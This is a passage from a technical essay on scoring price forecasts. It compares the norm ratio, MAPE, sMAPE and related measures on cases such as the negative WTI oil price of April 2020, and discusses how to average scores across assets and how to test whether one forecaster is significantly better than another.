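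Price spreads, the differences between two prices, have the same weakness. According to S&P Global (2020), US crude oil for delivery in May settled at 18.27 dollars a barrel on 17 April 2020, 6.76 dollars below the price for June. A forecast that was 50 cents too high for May and 50 cents too low for June would have missed the two prices by 2.7% and 2.0%, but it would have missed the spread by one dollar, or 14.8%. If the spread had been 10 cents, the same one-dollar error would have been 1,000%.

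Harkin and Liu (2024), in *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*, found negative hourly prices in the Irish day-ahead market in every year from 2019 to 2022. They rejected MAPE because it handles price spikes and values near zero poorly and favours methods that forecast too low. Instead, they divided the forecast error by the error of a simple forecast.

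The norm ratio would have been usable on their data, at least over whole quarters. The best models of each quarter had an average MAE of 7.3 in 2020, about 19% of that year's mean price. In the first nine months of 2022, the average MAE was five times as high, but only 15% of the mean price. The ratio may not be usable over a window covering a single windy night, because every price in it can be close to zero.

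### Why the zero has to mean something

Adding a constant k to a series and its forecasts leaves the errors alone but changes the denominator of the norm ratio:

‖e‖ / ‖y‖ becomes ‖e‖ / ‖y + k‖

Adding a large enough constant k to both the forecasts and the observed values makes any forecast look excellent, and a k that moves the observed values close to zero makes it look very poor. The score is therefore informative only if the zero point is not arbitrary. A miss of 2 degrees at 10 °C is a 20% error, but in Fahrenheit the same miss is 3.6 degrees at 50 °F, a 7.2% error. Prices do have a fixed zero point, because an asset with a price of zero costs nothing in any currency.

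Prices lose this property when analysts forecast their logarithms, as they often do, because a change of currency unit adds a constant to the logarithm. A share at 100 dollars has a natural log of 4.61, so a miss of 0.05 (about 5% of the price) gives a norm ratio of 1.1%. In cents, the log is 9.21 and the ratio is 0.5%. For a stablecoin at exactly one dollar, the log is zero and the ratio is undefined, but in cents the same miss gives a ratio of 1.1%.

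Standardising a series causes a similar problem. Many machine-learning researchers subtract a series' mean and divide by its standard deviation before they train a model. The division doesn't change relative errors, but subtracting the mean centres the values on zero, which inflates them. Forecaster A's share forecasts, which miss by 2 dollars a day, have a norm ratio of 2%. Once the mean is subtracted, the observed values are 0, 2, −2 and 0, and A's score is the total error of 8 divided by 4, or 200%. Converting the forecasts back into prices before scoring them avoids this. Hewamalage and colleagues report that researchers publishing at leading AI conferences apply MAPE even to series with values between −1 and 1, because they take it for a generic measure of forecast error.

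Returns and spreads both have a meaningful zero (an unchanged price for returns, two equal prices for spreads), but their values can be at or near it. A meaningful zero is therefore not enough by itself to make relative errors reliable.

### Cheap assets and collapsing ones

A low unit price does not distort the norm ratio. A token priced at 0.00001 dollars with a daily forecast error of 0.0000002 dollars has a norm ratio of 2%, the same as a share priced at 100 dollars with a daily error of 2 dollars. The one practical danger is rounding, because a data feed that stores dollar prices to two decimal places records a token worth 0.4 cents as zero.

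When a price collapses inside the window, the denominator of the L1 norm ratio combines two very different price levels. Suppose a token trades at 1.00 for two days and at 0.001 for the next two. A forecaster is exactly right before the collapse and predicts 0.011 after it, eleven times the true price. MAPE is 500%, while the L1 norm ratio is 0.02 divided by 2.002, or 1.0%.

Neither number is much use. A trader who bought after the collapse would find the forecast worthless and the 1% misleading. One who held the token throughout lost nearly everything on the third day and has little reason to care about the remaining tenth of a cent. If the window starts two days later, after the collapse, the norm ratio rises from 1.0% to 1,000%, even though the two bad forecasts are the same.

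### US crude oil on 20 April 2020

The best-known case of a price that crossed zero is the West Texas Intermediate (WTI) oil future for delivery in May 2020. A future is a contract to buy or sell at a later date. Anyone still holding this contract when it expired on 21 April had to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, where the storage tanks were nearly full. On 20 April the price fell from 17.73 dollars a barrel at the open to a settlement of −37.63, according to *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report by the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The negative price meant that sellers were paying others to take the contract, which had not happened in the 37 years since the exchange listed WTI.

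The May contract expired a day later, so covering a longer window requires the spot price, which is the price for immediate delivery. The table shows scores for the last-value forecast, calculated from the US Energy Information Administration's official daily series, *Cushing, OK WTI Spot Price FOB (Dollars per Barrel)*.

| April 2020 | Spot price | Last-value forecast | Absolute error | Percentage error |
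|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 19.82 | 19.96 | 0.14 | 0.7% |
| 17 | 18.31 | 19.82 | 1.51 | 8.2% |
| 20 | −36.98 | 18.31 | 55.29 | 149.5% |
| 21 | 8.91 | −36.98 | 45.89 | 515.0% |
| 22 | 13.64 | 8.91 | 4.73 | 34.7% |

With absolute values in the denominator, MAPE is 141.6%. The errors add up to 107.56 dollars and the absolute prices to 97.66, so the L1 norm ratio is 110.1%. A forecast of zero every day would have done better by either measure. Over the five trading days from 13 to 17 April, the last-value forecast had an L1 norm ratio of 4.6%.

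The largest percentage error falls on 21 April, the day after the crash, because the price was closer to zero than on the 20th, even though the dollar error was smaller. Prices near zero cause the difficulty, whether they are positive or negative. A forecaster who missed by 2 dollars on each of the five days would have a MAPE of 12.7% and a norm ratio of 10.2%, both quite ordinary. If oil had closed at −0.37 instead of −36.98, the same misses would have given a MAPE of 120% and a norm ratio of 16.4%.

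The daily prices went from one side of zero to the other without landing near it. During the day, the price had to pass through values near zero, so MAPE would have been far less stable on minute-by-minute prices.

The norm ratio still treats the negative price oddly. Because it uses absolute values, −36.98 counts as the largest price of the five days and gets 38% of the total weight. As the price falls further below zero, the denominator grows and the score for a given error falls.

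Omitting the absolute values from the denominator is worse. The MAD/Mean ratio of Kolassa and Schütz equals the L1 norm ratio when all prices are positive, but not here. The five prices sum to 23.70, giving a MAD/Mean of 454%. The three prices from 17 to 21 April sum to −9.76, giving −1,052%. MAPE has the same weakness if its denominator keeps the sign. The percentage error for 20 April becomes −149.5%, MAPE drops to 81.8%, and a worse forecast for that day would have lowered MAPE further.

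Whether a dataset contains the negative price can depend on how it was built. SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, reported that the June contract settled at 20.43 dollars on 20 April, down 4.60. For a series that had already switched to June, the last-value error that day was 22.5%. The CFTC staff also point to negative prices outside oil, for natural gas in West Texas in March 2019 and for electricity in Europe that May.

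### Floors and small constants

The simplest repair stops the denominator from falling below a chosen minimum. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a version of the L1 norm ratio, the relative total absolute error (RTAE), that does this with a constant C:

RTAE = mean of |eₜ| / max(C, mean of |yₜ|)

The constant has a unit, so the measure is no longer scale-free. Take C = 1 and forecaster A's token forecasts, which miss by one cent on an average price of ten cents. If prices are in dollars, the floor replaces 0.10 with 1, and A scores 1%. If they are in cents, the average price of 10 is above the floor, and A scores 10%. With prices in dollars, the floor treats every asset below one dollar as if it cost a dollar, so a forecast of three times the true price for a 0.0001-dollar token would score 0.02%.

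A very small constant in the denominator, say 0.00000001, barely changes the percentage errors for most assets, but it does little to fix the problem at zero, where the error becomes absurdly large instead of undefined. If the price is zero and the forecast is 1 dollar, the error is ten billion percent.

Setting the floor separately for each asset, for instance at 5% of its average price over the previous year, would make the scores independent of the price unit again. The 5% would still be arbitrary, and two analysts with different floors would get different scores whenever the floor applied.

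### Symmetric and arctangent versions

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) puts the forecast, ŷₜ, into the denominator alongside the observed value:

sMAPE = mean of 200% × |eₜ| / (|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|)

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) cannot exceed 200%. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), which Hewamalage and colleagues credit to Kim and Kim (2016), takes the arctangent of each absolute percentage error. The arctangent of a small number is almost the number itself, so an error of 10% counts as 0.0997, but no error can count as more than π/2, or about 1.57.

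Both limits prevent infinite scores, but a price near zero still dominates. The next table uses the earlier prices of 10, 10, 0.01 and 10. The forecast is 1 dollar too high on the three normal days, and the amount by which it is too high on the third day varies by column.

| Miss on the third day | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 2,508% | 258% | 7.5% |
| sMAPE | 56.2% | 48.8% | 7.1% |
| MAAPE | 0.465 | 0.443 | 0.075 |
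| L1 norm ratio | 13.3% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

Cutting the third miss from a dollar to ten cents hardly improves sMAPE or MAAPE, because both are already near their maximum for that day. Eliminating the remaining ten cents improves both greatly. When the observed value is exactly zero, every nonzero forecast gets the maximum error, and a correct forecast of zero makes both measures undefined.

sMAPE is close to useless for series that change sign. If the forecast and the outcome have opposite signs, the absolute error equals |y| + |ŷ|, so the score is 200% whatever their sizes. The oil price was negative on 20 April 2020, so forecasts of one cent and 1,000 dollars for that day both score 200%. A forecast of zero also scores 200% for any nonzero return. The last-value forecast, which implies a return of zero and scores 100% on returns under the norm ratio, therefore gets the worst possible sMAPE.

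An older definition of sMAPE omits the absolute values in the denominator, and Hyndman and Koehler point out that it can be negative. With the last-value forecast, it gives −592% for 20 April and −327% for 21 April, so the two worst days of the window would lower the average.

The name "symmetric" is misleading even for ordinary prices, because it means only that exchanging the forecast and the observed value leaves the score unchanged. If a share closes at 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and one of 110 scores 9.5%. A forecast of 111 scores 10.4%, so it scores better than 90 despite its larger error. Hewamalage and colleagues also define a symmetric version of WAPE, which adds the summed forecasts to the denominator and has the same flaw. This reversal can't happen on a single asset under the plain norm ratio.

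### Leaving out the undefined cases

Many studies skip observed values of zero. In *HopFormer*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) exclude only values that are exactly zero when they compute MAPE, and they add no constant to the denominator. This rule is precise enough to reproduce, but it removes a price of 0 and keeps a price of 0.01, which is nearly as harmful to the measure.

Their results on five series of hourly electricity prices suggest that this can change which model ranks first. Of the 11 models in the main comparison, a network called TFT had the lowest MAPE, 33.3%, just ahead of their own HopFormer at 34.4%. On the mean absolute scaled error, which divides by a simple forecast's average error on earlier data, HopFormer came first with 0.524 and TFT eighth with 0.737. Prices near zero are a plausible reason for the reversal, since they count heavily in MAPE, though the two measures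 also differ in other ways.

Skipping zeros also removes the forecasts made for them. Hewamalage and colleagues object that this treats accuracy at zero as unimportant, which may or may not be true. When the norm ratio is undefined, skipping the case removes a whole asset. If a token's price falls to zero before the window starts and stays there, the token drops out of the average. A comparison of cryptocurrency forecasts then leaves out the errors of everyone who predicted a recovery, which makes them look more accurate than they were.

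Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) set a stricter rule in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for a system that forecasts medicine sales. Analysts must report undefined denominators and the results they affect, and they may not replace the denominator with an arbitrary constant. They must also separate true zeros from missing data, which matters for asset prices because a zero may only mean that a feed failed. The rule is sensible, but it is untested because the paper's synthetic dataset of 10,950 daily records contains no zeros.

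### Denominators from other observed values

Another option is to divide by prices from outside the evaluation window. The scaled mean absolute error divides the average absolute error by the asset's mean price in the training period, which is the period used to fit the model. This measure is scale-free, and a crash inside the evaluation window can't shrink the denominator. But the score then depends on how far the price has moved since the training period and on how far back that period goes.

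For oil in the week of 20 to 24 April 2020, the last-value forecast had an MAE of 21.65 dollars, which is 108% of the average price in the previous week but 36% of the average in the week of 6 January. Using an older average has the opposite effect for a coin that has risen from an average of 1,000 dollars to 60,000, since a miss of 600 dollars is 1% of today's price but 60% of the historical average. Hewamalage and colleagues mark measures that divide by an average price as unsuitable for series with trends or random-walk behaviour, which include most asset prices.

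The training mean is a poor denominator for returns. A share with an average daily return of 0.05% and a typical forecast error of 1 percentage point would score 2,000%, and a share that fell over the training period would have a negative score. The mean of the absolute returns avoids both problems.

For prices, one compromise is to divide each day's error by a rolling average of the absolute price, for example over the previous 30 days. The denominator then follows the price with a delay. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest this kind of scaling for series whose level shifts. The analyst has to choose the number of days, and after a crash the denominator stays too high until the pre-crash prices have left the average.

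The pooled ratio divides by the observed values of the whole dataset, so its denominator is very unlikely to be near zero, but the most expensive asset can dominate the result again. The method is reasonable for series that share a unit and a similar level, such as electricity prices in neighbouring regions.

Errors in return forecasts don't need a denominator, because returns are already proportions of a price. An MAE of 1 percentage point means the same for a coin at 60,000 dollars as for a token at ten cents. An analyst can average these errors across assets directly, and a stablecoin with tiny returns adds almost nothing to the average instead of dominating it.

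## Averaging the ratios across assets

After computing a norm ratio for each asset, analysts have to combine the ratios into one score, and the method they choose can determine which forecaster ranks higher. In the three-asset example, forecaster A's ratios are 1% on the coin, 2% on the share and 10% on the token, and forecaster B's are 2%, 1% and 5%.

| Summary | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
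| Arithmetic mean | 4.33% | 2.67% | B |
| Pooled ratio | 1.00% | 2.00% | A |
| Geometric mean | 2.71% | 2.15% | B |
| Median | 2% | 2% | tie |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so A's geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 10. The median is the middle number.

### Every summary is a choice of weights

The arithmetic mean gives each ratio the same weight, but some assets influence it more than others. The token's price moves the most and is the hardest to forecast, so the token supplies 77% of A's score and 63% of B's. Comparing A and B by this mean therefore largely compares their token forecasts.

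Write Eᵢ for a forecaster's summed absolute errors on asset i, and Dᵢ for that asset's summed absolute prices. Then

arithmetic mean = (1/n) Σ Eᵢ / Dᵢ

pooled ratio = Σ Eᵢ / Σ Dᵢ = Σ sᵢ · Eᵢ / Dᵢ, where sᵢ = Dᵢ / Σ Dⱼ

A dollar of error on asset i adds 1/(nDᵢ) to the arithmetic mean, while pooling gives every dollar of error the same weight. The right-hand side shows that the pooled ratio is also an average of norm ratios, weighted by price. The coin has 99.8% of the weight and the token about 0.0002%, so the result depends almost entirely on the most expensive asset.

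The pooled ratio also depends on the unit in which the market quotes each asset. Suppose a data provider quotes the coin in thousandths, at about 60 dollars each. The forecasts and each asset's own norm ratio are unchanged, but the pooled ratio becomes 1.63% for A and 1.38% for B, so B now ranks ahead of A. The order flips once the unit is smaller than about 1/600 of a coin.

A pooled ratio makes more sense when the quantities are real holdings. Somebody with 80% of their money in the coin, 15% in the share and 5% in the token can use those percentages as weights, which gives A 1.6% and B 2.0%. With equal sums in each asset, the weights are those of the arithmetic mean and B wins. (Either way, the score measures errors on the separate positions. The error in the portfolio's total value can be smaller, because misses in opposite directions offset each other.)

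### Under a geometric mean, the denominator cancels

The geometric mean has a property that the arithmetic mean and the median lack: each asset's denominator cancels when one compares two forecasters. (The pooled ratio's single denominator cancels as well, but this leaves only the raw dollar totals, so the dearest asset still decides.) Let Aᵢ and Bᵢ be the norms of the two forecasters' errors on asset i, and let Dᵢ be the denominator they share. The ratio of their geometric means is

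(∏ Aᵢ/Dᵢ)^(1/n) / (∏ Bᵢ/Dᵢ)^(1/n) = (∏ Aᵢ/Bᵢ)^(1/n)

Each Dᵢ appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels. A's errors are half of B's on the coin and twice B's on the share and the token. The product of these ratios is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, and its cube root is 1.26. A's geometric mean is therefore 26% higher than B's, whatever the errors are divided by.

Without any division, the geometric mean of the raw daily absolute errors is 2.29 dollars for A and 1.82 dollars for B, which is again a gap of 26%. An analyst who uses a geometric mean only to rank forecasters therefore doesn't need the norm ratio's denominator, because it changes the level of the scores but not their order.

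If the ratios are averaged with an arithmetic mean, the choice of denominator can change the ranking. Suppose an analyst divides by each asset's average price in an earlier training period, when the coin traded at 5,000 dollars and the other two assets traded at today's prices. The coin ratios rise to 12% for A and 24% for B. The arithmetic means become 8% for A and 10% for B, so A now ranks first with the same forecasts. The medians, which were tied, become 10% for A and 5% for B, in B's favour. The geometric means are 6.21% for A and 4.93% for B, so A's is still 26% higher than B's.

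If one forecaster has the smaller error on every asset, that forecaster also has the lower average ratio under any shared denominator. The choice of shared denominator doesn't change the count of wins either, so B still beats A on two of the three assets.

The result holds only if the forecasters share one denominator per asset. It fails for sMAPE, whose denominator includes the forecast, and for forecasters scored on different days. It also fails for MAPE, which divides each day's error before summing over days, so there is no common factor to cancel.

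### Is cancellation worth having?

Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about how to average ratios, at first for comparing computers. Engineers time several programs on each machine and often divide the times by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean in 1986 because the choice of reference then doesn't affect the comparison. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the result is consistent but "consistently wrong", using an example from their paper. Two programs, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, take 20 and 40 units of time on processor X and 10 and 80 on processor Y. This mix takes longer on Y, with an average time of 38 against 28 on X, yet Y's geometric mean is lower, 23.0 against 26.4.

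Smith proposed adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference. Forecasters can do the same when the sum of their errors is meaningful, as a sum of seconds is. Dollar errors on real holdings have a meaningful sum, but the sum of dollar errors on one coin, one share and one token mostly reflects the choice of units.

Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, argue instead that the only correct way to average ratios is with logarithms, which lead to the geometric mean. That seems too strong for the norm ratio. Cancelling the denominator is useful when it is arbitrary, but the price is a meaningful denominator for somebody with the same sum of money in each asset. For them, cutting the token's error from 10% to 5% matters ten times as much as cutting the coin's from 1% to 0.5%, yet the geometric mean gives the two cuts equal weight. Armstrong and Collopy similarly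 object that relative error measures count reducing an error from 40 to 20 the same as reducing it from 10 to 5. They therefore consider such measures a poor guide to managers' decisions, though they still recommend a geometric mean for tuning a forecasting method.

### One near-perfect asset

A more practical drawback of the geometric mean is that a forecaster can come first by doing very well on one asset, even if it does badly on all the others. Hewamalage and colleagues credit this point to *Accuracy and accuracy-implication metrics for intermittent demand* (Boylan and Syntetos, 2006).

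For example, suppose one forecaster has a norm ratio of 2% on each of five assets. A rival has 5% on four of them and 0.01% on the fifth, a stablecoin. The rival's arithmetic mean is 4.0%, twice the first forecaster's, but its geometric mean is lower, at 1.4%. Any stablecoin ratio below about 0.05% would have given the rival the lower geometric mean.

The geometric mean breaks down when any ratio is exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other ratios are. This can easily happen with prices. If a data feed rounds to whole cents and a stablecoin stays at 1.00 throughout the window, the last-value forecast has zero error on that asset and therefore gets a perfect score over all hundred assets in a comparison.

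*fev-bench* describes the geometric mean as less sensitive to outliers, which is true for very large ratios, but ratios near zero affect it far more than they affect the arithmetic mean. The usual protection is to set ratios outside fixed limits to the nearest limit. Armstrong and Collopy used limits of 0.01 and 10. *fev-bench* uses 0.01 and 100, as does *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that divides each model's error by that of the last-value forecast.

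These limits suit ratios that are typically near 1. Norm ratios of prices are often around 0.01, so with the same lower limit, ratios of 0.2% and 0.9% would count as equal. Limits also make the ranking depend on the denominator again, because the denominator affects which ratios reach them. *fev-bench* therefore claims that the ranking is independent of the baseline only when every ratio is within the limits. For two forecasters of single assets, it is better to limit Aᵢ/Bᵢ, the ratio of their errors, because the denominator has already cancelled out.

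### Medians, trimming and a reversal in real data

The median resists outliers at both ends but ignores most of the information. If A cut its token error from 10% to 3%, its median would stay at 2%. Armstrong and Collopy found medians of little value for developing forecasting rules, because real improvements often left them unchanged. They also tested how well each measure's rankings agreed between subsamples. The average correlation was 0.40 for the median percentage error, 0.50 for the mean percentage error, and 0.70, the highest, for a count of how often a method beat the random walk. But a count ignores the size of the errors, so a method that wins narrowly on nine assets and fails badly on the tenth would still score well.

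Davydenko and Fildes show on real data that the choice of summary can change which forecasts look more accurate. They had 412 monthly sales series from a consumer-goods manufacturer, each with a statistical forecast and a version that the company's experts had adjusted by hand. The average norm ratio, which they call the mean of MAD/Mean, was 0.36 for the statistical forecasts and 0.37 for the adjusted ones, so the adjustments appeared to do slight harm. After trimming 5%, the averages were 0.33 and 0.31, which favored the adjusted forecasts.

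Their preferred measure, AvgRelMAE, divides each series' error by the statistical forecast's error and takes a geometric mean of these ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts. It showed a 10% improvement, and a geometric mean of the norm ratios with the same weights would have shown the same, because of the cancellation result. The disagreement therefore comes from how the ratios were averaged, not from dividing by sales instead of by the statistical forecast's error.

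The reversal occurs because a norm ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few very bad series can pull up the arithmetic mean. Trimming the extreme ratios reduces this effect, but Davydenko and Fildes object that it biases the mean of such a skewed distribution. They instead trim the logarithms of the relative errors, where ratios of one half and two are equally far from zero. Reporting both the arithmetic and the geometric mean lets readers see whether the result depends on a few assets.

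### Similar assets as repeated votes

Adding an asset to the list changes the weights of all the others. Suppose the list includes several large coins that move together, and A has a ratio of 1% and B a ratio of 2% on every one of them. B's lead then shrinks with each coin:

| Number of coins | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | tie |
| 2 | B | tie | A |
| 3 | B | A | A |
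| 6 | tie | A | A |
| 7 | A | A | A |

The extra coins add little information about either forecaster because they repeat the first coin's result. As coins are added, the arithmetic mean is the last average to change which forecaster ranks ahead, but only because the token's ratio dominates it.

One remedy is to average within groups of similar assets first and then across the groups. With seven coins in one group, A's group average is still 1% and B's is still 2%, so the overall result is the same as the original. Choosing the groups takes judgement, as does choosing which assets to include in an ungrouped list. *Timestral* (2026), a paper on a family of forecasting models, uses both kinds of weighting on one benchmark. Its win rates weight 187 tasks equally, while its aggregate errors weight the datasets equally, so a dataset with many tasks has more influence on the win rates. *fev-bench*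 avoids part of the problem by not reusing a dataset at several forecast horizons, because such tasks are correlated and add limited insight.

The freedom to choose assets also makes it easy to find a list that favours a particular forecaster. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) proposes ranking the models on subsets of the datasets, enlarging the subsets step by step, and watching how the ranking changes. The three-asset example has seven possible subsets. By the arithmetic mean, A wins on the coin alone, A and B tie on the coin and the share together, and B wins on the other five. A's supporters could still make A look better by reporting only the result for the coin, which would be accurate.

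Finalizing the list of assets before anyone sees the forecasts prevents this. The date of the list also matters, because a list of today's largest cryptocurrencies leaves out those that collapsed during the test period, which were probably among the hardest to forecast.

### Missing forecasts and different dates

Averages taken over different sets of assets are not comparable. If A had submitted no forecasts for the token, its average would be 1.5%, well below B's 2.67%, although the two tie on the assets they both forecast. Kazemzadeh and Naderi require anyone who reports a total that leaves out failed series to disclose the incomplete coverage. Readers also need the result for each asset to correct for the gap.

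Comparing ratios from different dates is just as misleading. In April 2020, the last-value forecast of US crude oil had a norm ratio of 4.6% from the 13th to the 17th and 110% from the 16th to the 22nd. Two people who used this forecast, one in each window, would seem to differ enormously in skill.

The cleanest solution is to score all forecasters on the assets and dates they have in common, but this can discard a lot of data. If ten forecasters each miss a random tenth of the assets, only about 35% of the assets have forecasts from all ten. Comparing forecasters two at a time keeps 81% of the assets for each pair, but the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

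Filling in missing scores keeps all the data. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, *fev-bench* gives it the error of its baseline, a seasonal version of the last-value forecast. For asset prices, this rule can reward forecasters for failing to answer. The last-value forecast had a norm ratio of 13.3% on the token over the last three days, so a forecaster who would have scored 30% would gain by not answering, while A, who scored 10%, would lose. Many forecasters would gain, since few methods reliably beat the last-value forecast on prices. A stricter rule could assign the worst score that any competitor got on the asset.

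### How much evidence the average contains

B's average norm ratio is 1.67 percentage points lower than A's. A's ratio minus B's is −1, 1 and 5 points on the three assets. The standard error of the average difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is 1.76 points, which is larger than the difference itself, so three assets are too few to show that B is better.

Assets that move together provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose two forecasters predict the prices of 100 assets for 20 days. One always predicts that every asset will rise by 1% the next day, and the other that every asset will fall by 1%. If the assets all rise together on 12 days and all fall together on the other 8, the first forecaster wins 1,200 of 2,000 comparisons. For 2,000 independent coin tosses, that would be almost nine standard deviations from an even split. But because the assets move together,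 the comparisons amount to only 20 independent tosses, and 12 or more heads in 20 come up about a quarter of the time.

What matters is the correlation between loss differences, meaning one forecaster's error measure minus the other's for the same asset and date. If n loss differences have equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average is as precise as the average of

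n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 assets with a correlation of 0.5, this is just under 2. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about 9. Further assets barely help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

Correlated prices don't always produce correlated loss differences. If a crash adds the same amount to both forecasters' errors, that amount cancels when you subtract one error from the other. This is a good reason to compare forecasters in pairs on the same dates instead of computing a separate margin of error for each. But the crash still affects the difference if one forecaster leaned high and the other low, as in the example with the 100 coins.

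*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops tests for this situation. It models each loss difference as the sum of a lasting average for that unit (a country or an asset), the unit's response to shocks that hit all units, and a remainder. Averaging over more units shrinks the remainder but not the effect of the common shocks, which averages out only over more dates.

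They found strong dependence of this kind in both applications. In one, they compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 and found little difference. In the other, they compared IMF inflation forecasts with a random walk for 127 countries and found a significant difference, especially before the financial crisis.

A simple version of such a test first averages over the assets and only then looks at the dates. Let aᵢₜ and bᵢₜ be the two forecasters' absolute errors on asset i at date t, and let mᵢ be the asset's average absolute price over the window. For each date, compute

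dₜ = (1/n) Σ (aᵢₜ − bᵢₜ) / mᵢ

with the sum running over the assets. The mean of dₜ over all dates is exactly the difference between the two average L1 norm ratios. The test divides this mean by its standard error, calculated from the variation of dₜ between dates. The 2,000 comparisons of the coin example become 20 numbers, which is the right sample size. If the forecasts look several days ahead, neighbouring dates share some of the same price moves, and the standard error has to allow for that too.

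A test of the average can show no difference between two forecasters even when they differ greatly within groups. If forecaster A is better on coins and forecaster B is better on shares by the same amount, the overall difference is zero. Akgun and colleagues therefore also provide a test of whether two forecasters are equally good in every group.

Resampling whole dates gives similar results with fewer formulas. The analyst draws dates at random with replacement until the new sample is as long as the original. Each drawn date includes the data for all assets and both forecasters, which preserves the dependence among them. The analyst then recomputes both average norm ratios and their difference, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Drawing blocks of consecutive dates also preserves the dependence between neighbouring days.

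Zhang and colleagues used this method with 10,000 draws to compare HopFormer with competing models. They called a lead stable only if it stayed significant under three different block lengths after they corrected for the number of comparisons. On the five electricity markets, only five of HopFormer's ten leads in scaled error were stable, even with 366 daily forecasts for each market.

Resampling assets instead of dates tests whether the result would hold for another selection of assets. *fev-bench* does this with its tasks. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) refines the method for two benchmarks with 97 and 98 test cases, many of which use the same data at different horizons. It keeps cases that share data together when resampling, which for cryptocurrencies would mean drawing groups of similar coins. But if every asset went through the same four weeks of a rising market, resampling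 the assets can't show what would have happened in a falling one. The Wilcoxon test that Davydenko and Fildes apply to their 412 sales series has the same limitation, since it counts each series as separate evidence although all the products came from one company.

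## Why a low ratio can reflect a calm price rather than skill

The last-value forecast takes no skill, yet one day ahead it scores around 0.4% on a typical currency and 3% on a typical cryptocurrency. The scores differ only because the cryptocurrency's price moves more. A low norm ratio is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it is compared with the last-value forecast's score on the same asset, over the same days and at the same horizon.

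### The score of a forecaster with no skill

Let s be an asset's daily volatility, the standard deviation of its daily proportional price changes. Suppose these changes are small and independent from day to day, and follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The last-value forecast predicts no change, so its error h days ahead is the whole price move over those h days. As a fraction of the price, this error is roughly the sum of the h daily changes.

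The variances of independent changes add up, so the sum has a variance of hs² and a standard deviation of s√h. The average absolute value of a normal variable x with mean zero and standard deviation σ is

E|x| = 2 ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dx = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

Putting s√h in place of σ gives

expected relative error ≈ s√(2h/π)

If the forecaster predicts each of the next seven days, the score averages over h = 1 to 7. The average of √h over those days is 1.93, and multiplying it by 0.80s gives 1.54s.

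| Last-value forecast | Currency (s = 0.5%) | Share (s = 1.5%) | Coin (s = 4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 0.40% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 7 days ahead | 1.06% | 3.2% | 8.4% |
| Average over days 1 to 7 | 0.77% | 2.3% | 6.1% |
| 30 days ahead | 2.2% | 6.6% | 17.5% |

The L1 norm ratio is close to these figures as long as the price stays near one level during the window. Under L2, the expected squared errors on the seven days are s², 2s² and so on up to 7s². They average 4s², so the score is about 2s.

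Real scores fit the formula reasonably well. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, forecast the S&P 500's next-day close over 966 trading days from September 2021 to July 2025. The last-value forecast had a MAPE of 0.817%. The formula gives that MAPE for a daily volatility of 1.02%, which is ordinary for a share index.

Errors also seem to grow with the horizon roughly as the square-root rule predicts. Starting from *PriceSeer*'s lowest three-day error of 2.14%, the rule predicts 2.76% at five days and 3.91% at ten, and the lowest actual errors were 2.53% and 4.30%. *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) measured errors in the base-10 logarithm of the price. The last-value forecast had an RMSE of 0.087 at one month and 0.172 at three, which correspond to typical misses by factors of about 1.2 and 1.5. The RMSE grew by a factor of 1.98,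 compared with the predicted 1.73, but each RMSE is based on only 11 yearly starting dates.

### Fat tails, changing volatility and drift

The assumption that price changes are small affects the formula's result less than its other assumptions do. For the coin at 30 days, an exact calculation with normally distributed changes in the logarithm of the price gives 17.8% instead of the formula's 17.5%.

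The assumption of normality matters more. Price changes have fat tails, so extreme moves are more common than under a normal distribution. A few extreme days raise the standard deviation a lot and the average move only a little. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the ratio of the standard deviation to the average move as about 1.25 for a normal variable and higher with fat tails. The formula therefore overstates the one-day score. If a share's daily changes follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, the factor of 0.80 falls to 0.64, and the share in the table scores 0.95% instead of 1.2%. Over longer horizons the factor rises back towards 0.80, because sums of many independent changes are closer to normal.

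The same book warns that finance professionals often quote the average absolute move when they mean the standard deviation, which makes volatility look 20 to 40% lower than it is. The formula doesn't need the 0.80 for such a figure, because the average absolute move is already the last-value forecast's one-day score.

Volatility also changes over time. Suppose it is 1% on half of the days and 3% on the other half. The overall standard deviation is 2.24%, for which the formula gives a last-value score of 1.78%, a little above the true average of 1.60%. But calm days tend to follow calm days, so a short window may contain only one kind of day, and the last-value forecast then scores 0.8% if the days are calm or 2.4% if they are volatile. Last year's volatility can therefore be a poor guide to this month's no-skill score. Computing the last-value forecast's actual score on the test days avoids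 the problem and takes one line of code.

Errors grow faster than √h if price moves tend to continue, and more slowly if they tend to reverse. A steady upward drift hardly matters at short horizons. For a share that rises by 10% a year, the drift adds well under 1% to the seven-day error and about 9% to the one-year error.

### Equal skill, unequal scores

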